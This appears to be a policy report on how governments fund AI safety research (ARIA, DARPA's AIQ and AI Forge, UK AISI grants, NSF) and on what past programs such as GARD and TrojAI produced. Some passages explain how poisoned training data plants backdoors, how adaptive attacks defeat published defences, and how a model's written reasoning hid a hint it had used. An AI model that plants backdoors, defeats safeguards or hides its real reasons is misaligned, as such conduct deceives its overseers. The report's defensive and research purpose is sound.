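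The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, a separate red team attacks it for one week, and in the last week everyone studies the results and agrees on the next target with ARIA. The schedule allows about seven cycles in 15 months, compared with two formal evaluations in three years for AIQ. ARIA can therefore notice a failing approach much sooner, although some hard problems will take more than six weeks.

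ARIA gives the blue teams grant agreements because nobody knows how much they will manage to prove. The red team has a service contract worth £2 million to £3 million, with payments tied to its reports, because ARIA knows exactly what it wants from that team. No organisation can join both a blue team and the red team. The programme director negotiates milestones with each grant winner, and the specifications and proofs must be public. If a blue team has taken no steps to put its software to use within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights to someone else.

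### What depends on one person's judgement

A strong director can act faster than a committee. NSF could not easily have dropped a third of a program after a few conversations, and a panel that had spent months on the applications might have felt obliged to pick a winner. The competing teams lost their chance at £18 million with little warning, but ARIA had funded them to prepare their proposals.

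Central control also lets a program manager combine many projects into one product. NSF's 20 known safety projects could all succeed without producing anything that worked together, while ARIA's 22 theory projects contribute to a common language. The risk is that one mistake could affect all of ARIA's projects. Ammann describes the use of category theory as a bet, and at least six of the 22 project titles refer to it. If it proves a poor foundation for practical tools, much of the theory will lose its value at once, whereas a mistaken assumption in one NSF project would not affect the other 19.

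The machine-learning award shows the benefits and risks of relying on one person. The £18 million plan was justified in 2024 by Dalrymple's forecast of AI progress, and ARIA cancelled it in 2025 because Dalrymple had revised that forecast. The chief executive and chief technology officer approved the cancellation, but ARIA's account mentions no outside review. An outside panel could have slowed the decision without improving it. A better safeguard would have been to state in 2024 which advances in commercial AI would make the award unnecessary. The director could still have acted quickly, and outsiders could have checked whether those conditions had been met.

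Fixed terms also mean that the person who designs a program may leave before its final evaluation. ARIA was fortunate to have a successor who already knew the program well. DARPA may need a successor too, since AIQ will run for about four years from its announcement to the end of SRI's expected term.

DARPA's military purpose affects which topics it funds more than who can see the results. AIQ is unclassified and open to foreign applicants. DARPA encourages open-source software and expects to place no limits on publishing fundamental research. But contribution to DARPA's mission is the second most important selection criterion. A manager could easily justify research on whether a drone recognises its surroundings, but would struggle to justify a program on chatbots that flatter lonely users. A country that left AI safety research to its defence agencies would neglect many civilian risks.

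Some military research becomes useful to civilians. ARIA's main evidence that its cybersecurity plan can work is HACMS, a DARPA program that used mathematical proofs to protect vehicles, including a manned helicopter, from hackers. ARIA said that Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, would become its chief executive in February 2026. Dalrymple was already citing HACMS in November 2025, when cybersecurity was only the "leading hypothesis" for the ARIA program's new direction. Fisher is well qualified to judge such work, but ARIA should also seek advice from people who doubt that the success of HACMS can be repeated on much larger systems.

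## Selection by pitch to a government council: AI Forge

AI Forge has a program manager, Matthew Marge, but a governing council led by DARPA and NSF chooses the projects after university teams pitch for funding. In most DARPA programs, one manager recommends the teams. DARPA and NSF announced the program on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with US CAISI. It follows America's AI Action Plan, the federal AI strategy of July 2025, which recommended a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

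### How companies and agencies chose the topics

At the January 2026 workshop, the eight AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a set of problems, which DARPA wrote up as 15 research challenges, five in each area. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities will do all the work.

Agencies know what they need. Companies know which problems they are neglecting, but they also have reason to suggest work they want someone else to pay for and to keep quiet about problems that would embarrass them. DARPA has not published who proposed what.

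One interpretability challenge concerns AI agents that fail only after a long series of steps. Suppose an agent that manages spare parts for a fleet of trucks misreads a delivery note on its second day and saves the mistake in its memory, then orders the wrong engines 400 steps later. The investigators cannot look inside the model, but they have copies of the agent's memory and files from every step, so they can restart it from step 200 several times. If it usually orders the wrong engines again, the cause probably lies in the first 200 steps, and if it usually orders the right ones, the cause came later. They can repeat this test, halving the range each time, and find the step responsible in about nine rounds.

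This search works badly when no single step is to blame, such as when the agent's behaviour drifted gradually. DARPA wants methods for such cases, and also tools that monitor agents continuously and keep verifiable records, so that an operator can work out who or what was responsible.

One robustness challenge is poisoned training data. Developers train large models on so much material from the internet that DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee all of it is clean. A few malicious files can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker can trigger later. DARPA is asking for ways to limit the damage even if nobody finds the files.

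One defense against poisoned training data is to split the data into 101 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned file affects only one model, so 20 poisoned files can change at most 20 votes. Moving 20 votes from one answer to another changes the lead by 40. If the winning answer leads by more than 40 votes, the attacker cannot have changed the result. The guarantee is exact, but a language model trained on one percent of the data would be much weaker than one trained on all of it. A research team would have to find a method that weakens the model less.

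The control challenges cover ways to limit what AI agents may do, correct them while they are running, and predict how they will behave once deployed.

DARPA's first six-monthly revision cut the list of challenges from 15 to nine, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Assurance became a fourth area, formed partly from an interpretability challenge on how to check scientific results that are beyond human experts. Control now includes AI systems that do their own research and development. The new list has no obvious successor to an earlier challenge on tracing where the parts of an AI system came from.

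Unsuccessful applicants may revise an idea and submit it again, but only if it fits the new list. Frequent changes to the list keep the program current, but researchers cannot count on a topic lasting long enough to build a group around it.

### What the companies give and get

*Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) described the program as an exchange. AI companies supply computing power and credits for using their models, and security agencies supply use cases and realistic data. In return, the companies get early access to software, a share in the intellectual property and a chance to meet potential recruits, while the agencies get demonstrations and prototypes. Each group has its own advisory board.

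The exchange could give university teams access to models they could not otherwise afford to study. But credits normally let a team send requests to a model without seeing the numbers inside it. That is enough for the challenge of investigating the agent that ordered the wrong engines, which assumes no access to the model's internals. Another interpretability challenge is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision. A team working on that would need special access from a company or an openly released model.

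Companies may also have some influence over the choice of projects. In June, DARPA asked universities to describe their research and told them that company representatives could review the responses after joining the forum, the body of universities, companies and agencies that runs AI Forge. The published procedure leaves the decision to the council and gives companies no formal vote, but it does not rule out their advice. A rule like the one NSF set for its philanthropic partners would be useful for any proposal to look for flaws in a participating company's models.

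AI Forge moves NSF toward military priorities. NSF expects the program to benefit all Americans as well as national security, and some of the research should do both. For example, a hospital would want to trace an AI agent's mistake as much as an army would. But a civilian problem with no military relevance is unlikely to make a list that companies and security agencies wrote.

### The request for information

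Before asking for proposals, DARPA published a request for information, which let universities describe their abilities without applying for money. Each university had three weeks to send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by a senior official such as the provost. In its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, for example, the University of Colorado Boulder's research office asked people across the campus about their expertise, equipment and past work.

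In its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked universities to rank the three areas by interest and say whether they could handle sensitive or classified information. It also asked whether they had ever signed a subcontract with federal terms within 30 days of being chosen, and if not, what had delayed them. That was sensible to ask before designing a program of one-year projects.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of urgent, nationwide demand. They are weaker evidence than that, because responding committed a university to nothing and was an obvious step for any research office that hoped to apply later. The number does show that many universities were willing to consider DARPA's terms, because DARPA told those that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond.

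In late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, including Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Central Arkansas. The list did not include Stanford, which won several Alignment Project awards, or Princeton, which won an award from NSF's safety program. The two universities may have disliked the terms or not responded in time. Their researchers can still join a team led by a university on the list.

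### From abstract to demonstration

The procedure has six main steps:

1. A university joins the forum, for which it needs no existing federal contract. The nonprofit Riverside Research then sends members the call.
2. The university submits an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. It adds CVs, a signed letter of endorsement, estimates of staff and computing, and a list of any existing intellectual property it plans to use.
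3. The governing council decides which teams to invite to Pitch Day.
4. The lead researcher or a co-lead presents the project, preferably in person. Universities generally pay for the trip themselves.
5. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

A live pitch lets officials question the people who would do the work, and a weak answer can reveal a problem that five polished pages hide. But it also rewards good speakers. The final demonstration similarly favors topics that are easy to show, because a team can show officials a working monitor much more easily than a theorem.

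The council that picks a project also watches its final demonstration, and its members may be reluctant to conclude they chose badly. DARPA's AIQ program avoids this problem by having separate teams test the theorists' predictions. AI Forge could do the same for any project that produces software.

### How much a project can cost

*Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (Marge, 2026), a letter to researchers, gave an early planned award range of $750,000 to $3 million or higher, as did the official request for information. The call that followed capped first-cycle projects at $1.5 million. The cap excludes computing, which may explain some of the difference.

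DARPA also said in the request that it expected to make "several" awards a year. If that means six, full awards would cost $9 million a year plus computing, compared with $30 million for ten awards every six months. If half of the 129 institutions applied in each cycle and three won, the award rate would be under 5 percent, lower than in either of the large British competitions.

The cap is generous for a single year, since NSF's Synergy projects had the same maximum but could last up to four years. AI Forge teams can spend the money on staff, students, travel, subcontractors and "course buyouts", which pay a university to release a professor from teaching. The lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of their working time on the project.

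### Whom the rules favour

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle. If it submits several, only the first that meets the requirements goes to review, according to GovSignals. This stops a few famous universities from flooding the competition and gives a small university as many chances as MIT. But it also excludes MIT's second-best idea, even if that idea is better than most other universities' best. A university with several interested groups has to choose among them first, and its administrators may favour a well-known professor over a junior researcher with a better idea. NSF let universities submit any number of proposals to its safety program, which avoided this problem but meant more proposals to read.

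Only US universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot take part, even as subcontractors. Independent nonprofits cannot lead a project, which is odd for a program about AI control because Redwood Research, which specialises in that subject, could take part only through a university and with Riverside Research's approval. The rule makes sense if the main aim is to train students and build up university research, but it is a poor way to find the best team for each challenge.

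Lead and co-lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can work on a project, even as its technical lead, but each must submit forms and get government approval before taking part in the pitch phase. Permanent residents must submit the same forms and two identification documents.

Secrecy is a weak reason for these restrictions because the research is unclassified and teams are expected to release what they make, preferably under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence or, with government approval, a similar one. A better reason is to protect the companies' models and the agencies' data during the project. Even so, AIQ accepts foreign applicants, and AI Forge could have limited the checks to people who need access to sensitive material.

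The 12-month limit may matter more than any eligibility rule. As with the British systemic safety grants, hiring could use up much of the year, and a doctoral student needs funding for several years. The limit therefore favours groups that already have staff, software and a half-finished idea, which are also the groups most likely to have done the work without a grant.

A short project is a reasonable way to test whether a monitor catches an agent's mistakes, but a bad way to find out why models develop unintended goals or whether a defence still works after attackers have studied it for two years. DARPA says it wants to build a lasting research community, and one-year awards will do little for that unless successful teams can get more money. Under the published rules, a university can apply again in later cycles, but a successful project is not guaranteed continued funding.

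### What had happened by late 2026

DARPA's forum had closed the first cycle by 27 August 2026, about two months after universities responded to the request for information. On 26 August, GovSignals listed no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA's program page still listed no winners in late October.

On 25 November, GovSignals was displaying the second list of challenges beside an outdated notice that the next schedule would appear on 23 October. Neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced by then that Pitch Day had taken place or that any university had won an award. The council may have chosen teams whose subcontracts were still under negotiation, or the first cycle may have been running late.

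## How long the money takes to arrive, and whether rounds repeat

AI Forge had named no winners by late November 2026, 16 months after the White House's AI Action Plan recommended such a program. Whether that is slow depends on how the other funders did and on when the count starts. A minister may announce a fund months before anyone can apply, and a winning team may wait months more for its first payment. Four intervals make the programs easier to compare:

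- Announcement to opening: the time between a government's promise of money and the first day it accepts applications. Researchers can do little in this period because they don't know the rules.
- Opening to deadline: the time applicants have to find partners, write a proposal and get their employer's approval. A short interval favours people with a half-written proposal.
- Deadline to decision: the time the funder takes to review the applications and choose.
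- Decision to first payment: the time for final checks, a signed agreement and, in many programs, the first stretch of work.

| Program | Announcement to opening | Opening to deadline | Deadline to decision (planned) | Deadline to award or public announcement (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | none | about 3 months | 6 months | at most 200 days |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | 146 days | 42 days | about 66 days | 80 to 198 days |
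| UK Challenge Fund | none | 149 days | within 84 days of applying | – |
| Alignment Project | none | 42 days | 56 to 70 days | 163 days |
| DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) | none | 70 days | – | 275 days for one team |
| AI Forge, first cycle | 21 to 87 days | under 66 days | – | over 90 days, with no winners announced |

The last column needs careful reading because a funder may tell the winners weeks before it tells the public. The table leaves out the fourth interval because none of these funders appears to have published when it made its first payments, but their rules on agreements and claims allow a rough estimate.

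### The Alignment Project's missing three months

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and accepted applications from the same day. It planned a quick competition, with expressions of interest due on 10 September, a shortlist on 17 September, full proposals due on 15 October and decisions between 5 and 19 November. The UK government announced the 60 awards on 20 February 2026, 163 days after the first deadline and 93 days after the last planned decision date.

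If the earlier dates held, shortlisting and proposal writing took 35 of the 163 days. The other 128 covered review, decisions and any delay by AISI in announcing the results. Ministers announced the awards on the closing day of an international AI summit in India, so some applicants may have heard well before the public did.

A shortage of money probably caused part of the delay. By early December, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, was appealing for donors, writing that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. With the original £15 million, that put the total needed at £28 million to £32 million, a little more than the £27 million the fund eventually had. By waiting, AISI could fund nearly twice as many projects.

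AISI could have avoided making everyone wait by funding the strongest proposals in November with the money it had and adding others as donors joined. A professor who hears in November can advertise a research post for the spring, while one who hears in late February is unlikely to have anyone at work by the summer.

### How fast were the "fast grants"?

The British government announced the systemic safety grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published the same day, said AISI would "shortly" invite proposals. AISI did so on 15 October, almost five months later. The government had changed in between, after a general election in July. Michelle Donelan was technology secretary when the UK government published *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, and Peter Kyle held the post when the competition opened.

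Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* quoted AISI as saying that applying should be "fast and easy". "Fast" may have referred to the paperwork, as AISI kept the first application simple, with only an approximate budget. But the short form was little help to applicants, who had to wait 146 days to fill it in.

According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, applicants had until 26 November, successful ones would hear at the end of January 2025, and the first grants would follow in February. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) intended to notify shortlisted teams in mid-December and wanted their detailed budgets by 9 January, so many university finance offices would have lost much of that time to the Christmas holidays. AISI also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. A lottery among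 similar proposals can spare reviewers long arguments over small differences, but AISI has not said whether it used one.

The AI Security Institute announced the 20 winners at least 80 days after the deadline, and probably no more than 198. It made the announcement under its new name, so no earlier than 14 February 2025, and it was already describing the projects as under way before a webinar on 12 June. The announcement came at least 268 days after the Seoul summit. By comparison, the Alignment Project took 205 days from launch to announcement.

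### NSF's six months and the Challenge Fund's 12 weeks

NSF aims to tell applicants within six months of a deadline whether it will fund them. The first deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was 26 May 2023, which made the target date 26 November. Mallon reported the University of Pennsylvania's two awards on 12 December, 200 days after the deadline. University news articles usually appear some time after the award, so NSF probably met its target or narrowly missed it.

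NSF and the Alignment Project therefore took similar lengths of time. AISI's short first application saved applicants some writing but did not get them an answer much sooner. Its original calendar would have given them one in 56 to 70 days, about a third of NSF's six months.

The Challenge Fund set the most ambitious target. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported that the fund promised a decision within 12 weeks of submission. AISI's own timetable allowed two to four weeks for the shortlist, typically two weeks for a full application and up to four weeks for the final decision. These stages total eight to ten weeks, which leaves at least two weeks for delays.

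The promise looks feasible. More than 100 applications in three months is about eight a week, and AISI could start on each one as soon as it arrived. But without a published list of awards or decision dates, outsiders cannot check whether AISI kept the promise. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's website for public contracts, gives the closing date as 1 August 2025, so the last applicants should have heard by 24 October. The same notice lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contract. A one-day research contract is implausible, so the date is almost certainly a placeholder and not evidence of a long delay.

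AISI could settle the matter by publishing the median time from submission to decision. It would not need to identify a single applicant.

### The road to AI Forge

The Action Plan recommended the program in July 2025. DARPA drew its research challenges partly from the workshop held in January 2026 (DARPA, 2026). It announced the program on 1 June 2026, just over ten months after the recommendation, and began by asking universities for information. Responses were due on 22 June, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which reproduces Marge's letter to researchers. The first call for abstracts came that summer, about a year after the recommendation.

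Some of that year was useful because the companies and agencies had to agree on the problems, and asking universities questions could reveal contract terms that would cause delays later. But the research topics get older while the organisers prepare. A project that starts in December 2026 will finish in December 2027, almost two years after the workshop. DARPA published its second list of challenges before it had announced any project from the first.

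An ordinary DARPA program can also be slow to pay. SRI International received its AIQ award 275 days after full proposals were due, though other AIQ teams may have started sooner. Still, a single program manager's power is more useful for changing a program quickly than for getting contracts signed.

### After the decision

Before it pays, a government funder has to confirm that the winning organisation exists, can receive public money and is likely to spend it properly. These checks are called due diligence. The funder also needs a signed agreement and a budget that follows its rules on costs. A missing document or a disagreement between lawyers can delay any of these steps.

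Under the Alignment Project's rules, a winner had two weeks to sign the funding agreement and had to start the project within two weeks of signing. Payments were monthly and came after the work. If AISI sent an agreement on 20 February 2026 and the winner used all the time allowed, the first month of work would have ended on 20 April, 222 days after the September deadline. AISI would then have had to check the team's report before paying. Winners who received their agreements before the public announcement could have been paid sooner.

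Two weeks is tight for a university, because its lawyers may want to discuss who can use the results or whether a funder can delay a paper. DARPA used a benchmark of 30 days when it questioned universities for AI Forge.

In the systemic safety grants, up to 30 percent of a project's cost could go to foreign partners, but UKRI paid the British lead organisation, which had to check those partners and pass on their share. A researcher in Montreal might therefore have to wait for UKRI to pay a lead organisation in Oxford, and then for that organisation to send the money on.

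A funder can save time by doing the paperwork before the final decision. AISI asked all 82 applicants shortlisted for systemic grants for detailed budgets and due diligence information. The 20 winners could then start sooner, but the other 62 did the work without getting a grant. This is reasonable when a shortlisted team has a good chance of winning, as in the Alignment Project, where 59 percent of shortlisted teams won. It is harder to justify for the systemic grants, where 24 percent won. AISI could have asked those applicants for basic company and charity details first, then asked only the winners for full budgets.

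### Payment in arrears

Payment in arrears means the funder pays after the work is done or the money is spent. This protects taxpayers, because a funder can stop paying a project that has gone wrong more easily than it can recover money it has already paid out. But the grantee has to cover the costs until the government pays.

The size of that loan depends on the payment terms. Under the original terms, which paid only at the end, a nonprofit with a £200,000 Challenge Fund grant would have had to cover the whole sum. Now that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has switched to monthly payments, the nonprofit would have to cover about £33,000 at most, assuming it spends evenly over 12 months (about £16,700 a month) and AISI takes a month to check and pay each claim.

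Borrowing the money at 8 percent a year would cost around £8,000 under the old terms and £2,000 under the new ones. Many small organisations could not get the larger loan at any interest rate.

Monthly payments are still difficult for projects with uneven costs. A team that needs £40,000 of equipment in its first week has to buy it and wait to be paid back. The payments also depend on reports against milestones, and research can miss them. If a proof planned for March takes until May, the mathematician still needs a salary in April. Funders can avoid this problem by letting an honest account of what the team tried count as a milestone, even when the result is late.

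For both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, AISI said it might make one advance payment in exceptional circumstances. It would decide case by case and write the payment into the funding agreement. An applicant with no savings therefore could not know, when deciding whether to apply, if it could cover its costs until the grant money arrived.

Automatically advancing one month's costs to organisations with small reserves would be fairer, and the risk is modest. Suppose the £5 million Challenge Fund made 25 one-year awards of £200,000 and gave every grantee a month's money in advance. If two grantees collapsed immediately and AISI recovered nothing, it would lose about £33,000, or 0.7 percent of the fund.

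Payment in arrears strains small organisations, and so does having to cover part of the cost themselves. In the systemic grants, UKRI normally paid 80 percent of the full cost of subcontracted work. A charity that hired an outside laboratory for £50,000 would have to find £10,000 elsewhere, and UKRI would not reimburse it later. Universities are used to such shortfalls and have other income to draw on.

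### The second Alignment Project round

When the AI Security Institute announced the first awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, it had written on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there, and no replacement appears to have opened by mid-October.

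One possible explanation is that AISI lost the people who ran the fund. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) announced a move back to California for family reasons and plans for a new nonprofit. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (Irving et al., 2026) then introduced that nonprofit, which will work on alignment. Its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's Alignment Team, which ran the Alignment Project, and more AISI researchers are joining them.

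The other possible explanation is money. AISI raised £12 million of the first round's £27 million after seeing the applications, and it might not have wanted to do that again. Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million initially, about three to four times the value of the Alignment Project, and may approach some of the same donors.

The staffing explanation fits the timing better. In February, AISI had just finished raising money and was confident enough to promise another round. The departures became public afterwards. The fund also needed alignment specialists to read 800 applications and coach 101 applicants. But Irving doesn't connect the departures with the second round in either text, and AISI may have dropped the round for an unrelated reason.

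If staffing was the reason, AISI's method has a weakness. NSF can rerun a competition with a new program officer and a new panel because most of its expertise comes from outside. A fund built around a few specialists needs deputies who can take over, as ARIA had when Dalrymple stepped down.

The cancelled round matters most to the 41 applicants whom AISI shortlisted but did not fund. Each had worked for several weeks with a research sponsor, and a second round would have let them use that work. Funding them all at the average award would cost about £18 million. AISI could still ask them for permission to show their proposals to other funders, which would cost almost nothing.

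Resolution may also make grants to other organisations in future, so some of AISI's expertise could still benefit outside researchers. But Resolution is a private nonprofit that would choose the projects itself, and it has its own large research program to fund.

### Later phases and other programs

The government said it would release the rest of the £8.5 million for systemic safety grants as further phases opened. AISI told applicants that a main test of the first phase was whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in the second. The first phase's 12-month projects should have finished by mid-2026, but AISI does not appear to have opened a second phase.

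The remaining £4.5 million may have gone into the Challenge Fund or the Alignment Project, both of which AISI launched in 2025. That change of priorities would have been defensible, but it would have moved the money away from the people the first phase was meant to prepare, such as specialists in workplace safety and local government, who are unlikely to have an alignment proposal ready.

NSF held both rounds announced in its call, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and had never promised a third. Cuts to American science since 2025 came too late to affect either competition, though they made a renewal less likely. The Trump administration asked Congress to reduce NSF's 2026 budget by more than half.

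The cuts probably reached some existing awards. In 2025 NSF ended its grants to Harvard and suspended those to UCLA during the administration's disputes with the two universities. Both universities had first-round projects in the safety program. Federal judges had ruled against both actions by early September, but a laboratory that loses its income for a few months may permanently lose a researcher it can no longer pay. Most of NSF's other cancellations that year were of grants on subjects such as diversity and misinformation, which the safety program hardly covered.

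Canada has made awards the most steadily, and in the smallest sums. CIFAR made its first ten grants in 2025, started research networks that November, announced the four alignment projects on 19 February 2026, and announced a further round in March. A Canadian researcher who misses one competition can therefore hope for another within months. However, Brooks reported that a second year of funding for the alignment projects was only a possibility. CIFAR needs to tell those grantees well before early 2027 whether they can keep their staff.

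## What the completed defence and intelligence programs produced

Four completed American programs offer the longest record for judging what public money for AI safety can produce. DARPA ran Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), Assured Autonomy and GARD, and IARPA ran TrojAI. All four began before the release of ChatGPT and worked mostly on networks far smaller than today's language models.

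| Program | Launched | Problem | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2017 | AI systems that cannot explain their decisions | Experiments with users |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Vehicles with parts trained from data | Proofs, simulations and monitoring |
| GARD | 2019 | Inputs that an attacker has altered | Shared software for attacking defences |
| TrojAI | 2019 | Secret triggers planted in a model | Blind tests run by NIST |

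### Assured Autonomy: evidence that vehicles are safe

DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in the summer of 2017 with a meeting for potential applicants, according to Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017). In its briefing, DARPA said engineers could give evidence that an electronic brake was safe if a driver's pedal worked it, but not if a camera and a trained network controlled it.

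According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, existing assurance methods assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", which adds monitoring of vehicles on the road or in the air to the evidence engineers gather during design. Galois' *Assured Learning* project, for example, aimed to verify these vehicles and detect anomalies in their surroundings.

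One tool from the program is NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University. It takes a range of possible inputs and calculates every output that a network could produce from them. Suppose a tiny network sets a car's braking force from the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, using two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 40 − d)

h₂ = max(0, d − 25)

force = 3h₁ + 2h₂

The engineers need a force of at least 35 whenever the obstacle is 20 to 30 metres away. A quick check that treats the neurons separately puts h₁ between 10 and 20 and h₂ between 0 and 5, so the force lies between 30 and 70. This doesn't confirm the requirement, because the lower bound of 30 is below 35.

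But the two neurons cannot both be at their lowest at the same time, because both depend on d. An exact check splits the range at 25 metres, where h₂ switches on. Below 25 metres the force is between 45 and 60, and above it between 40 and 45. The car therefore always brakes hard enough, even at distances that nobody tested.

Each extra neuron that can switch on or off within the range may double the number of pieces to check. One of NNV's main test cases was an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 neurons each, whereas even a modest language model has hundreds of thousands.

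Networks that process camera images raise another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for every image a camera might record. Boeing and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley therefore searched for failures in an experimental Boeing system that used a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. The researchers ran the system in a flight simulator, where software varied the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's starting position to find conditions that made it fail. In some of them the aircraft left the runway. The researchers worked out the causes and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures, but the search could not prove that none remained.

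A monitor can help with the failures that testers miss. Koutsoukos evaluated monitors on airport images, self-driving data and an underwater vehicle in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. In one common design, a network learns to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error is a warning sign. The monitor compares each new image's error with those from, say, 1,000 ordinary images, and raises an alarm if three or fewer of those were at least as large.

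This design limits false alarms to about 0.4 percent of ordinary images, as long as conditions stay similar. At ten images a second, that is still more than 100 false alarms an hour, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several images. The calculation gives no limit on how many dangerous images the monitor will miss.

DARPA promised publicly available tools, and the *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* was still online in November 2025, but that is weak evidence that vehicle makers use the tools. DARPA's program had a clearer effect on research. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program took up much the same problem in 2023, and many of its grants went to specialists in the same fields.

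### GARD: why defences kept failing

DARPA launched GARD in February 2019 because existing defences protected a model only against the specific attacks they were designed to stop. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team in a four-year project.

Researchers who invented a defence usually also chose the attacks for testing it, which made weak defences look strong. GARD gave everyone the same tools:

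- Armory, a testbed, runs a defence against known attacks in realistic scenarios. DARPA wanted other researchers to be able to repeat the results.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences. It began outside the program, and GARD paid to develop it further.
- APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed patches designed to confuse a model that recognises objects. ExecutiveGov (2021) described it as a benchmark for physical attacks, which are harder to test than changes to a digital file.

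GARD's manager hoped the tools would help researchers avoid common mistakes, such as trusting a defence that only disrupts the standard attack's calculations. In that attack, the attacker calculates which small change to each pixel of an image would most increase the model's error, makes those changes and repeats the process. A defence can disrupt the calculation, for instance by adding a step that rounds off pixel values, without making the model any harder to fool. The standard attack then fails, so the defence appears to work until an attacker calculates the changes using a smooth approximation of the rounding step.

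This mistake was widespread. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues examined 13 recently published defences and got past all of them by designing an attack for each. In October 2025 a larger group, again including Tramèr and Carlini, got past 12 defences for language models in much the same way. The group's attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

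GARD therefore improved testing more than protection. A buyer who can run a strong, standard set of attacks is less likely to trust a defence that does not work, but neither GARD nor anyone else has produced a defence that stops every attack of this kind.

The program also has the clearest link to military practice. DARPA passed the program's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). By 2025, that office's tools for testing military AI included HEART, a version of ART adapted for the purpose.

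### XAI: whether explanations help people

The XAI program tested its results on people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions a user might want an AI system to answer, including why it made a decision, when it would fail and how to correct it. Eleven teams built systems that tried to answer such questions, while a separate group studied the psychology of explanation. The teams' tasks fell into two broad areas, analysing data, such as images, and supervising autonomous machines (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*).

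The basic experiment gave some users an AI system's answers alone and others the same answers with explanations. Researchers then measured how satisfied the users were, how well they could predict the system's behaviour and how well they did the task.

One of these measures can improve while another does not. Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 images. An analyst who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. If explanations help the analyst correct half of the system's mistakes without rejecting any right answers, the score rises to 90. But persuasive explanations might instead make the analyst more confident in accepting every answer, which would raise satisfaction and leave the score at 80.

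About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, most of them online and without supervision. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues), the program's managers reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and could make it worse if they took too much effort to understand. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

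Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. An engineer fixing a network needs different information from a soldier deciding whether to trust it. This is a modest conclusion for a four-year program, but it was worth establishing because many researchers had been judging explanations by whether they looked sensible to other researchers.

The program also released a toolkit of the teams' software, called XAITK. The Pentagon's testing suite includes a version of the XAITK tools that show which parts of an image influenced a model's decision.

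Language models have since changed the problem, because they can produce a fluent explanation of anything. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. XAI's experiments could measure whether such an explanation helped a user, but an explanation can help on ordinary tasks and still hide the real reason for an answer.

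### TrojAI: a public test for hidden behaviour

Trojans are also called backdoors. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. The model would pass ordinary tests, because ordinary photographs would not include the patch.

IARPA invited proposals in 2019, and research began in 2020. The chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and SRI International led the four teams. NIST ran the tests with help from three research laboratories. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover more kinds of AI and to work on removing trojans as well as detecting them.

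The tests were the program's best feature. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, describe how they worked:

1. NIST and its partners trained a large set of models and planted trojans in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret.
3. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. NIST ran it on the secret models with no internet connection and no help from the team.
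4. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a trojan. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, where outside researchers could also compete.
5. NIST kept a further set of models in reserve to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the secret test.

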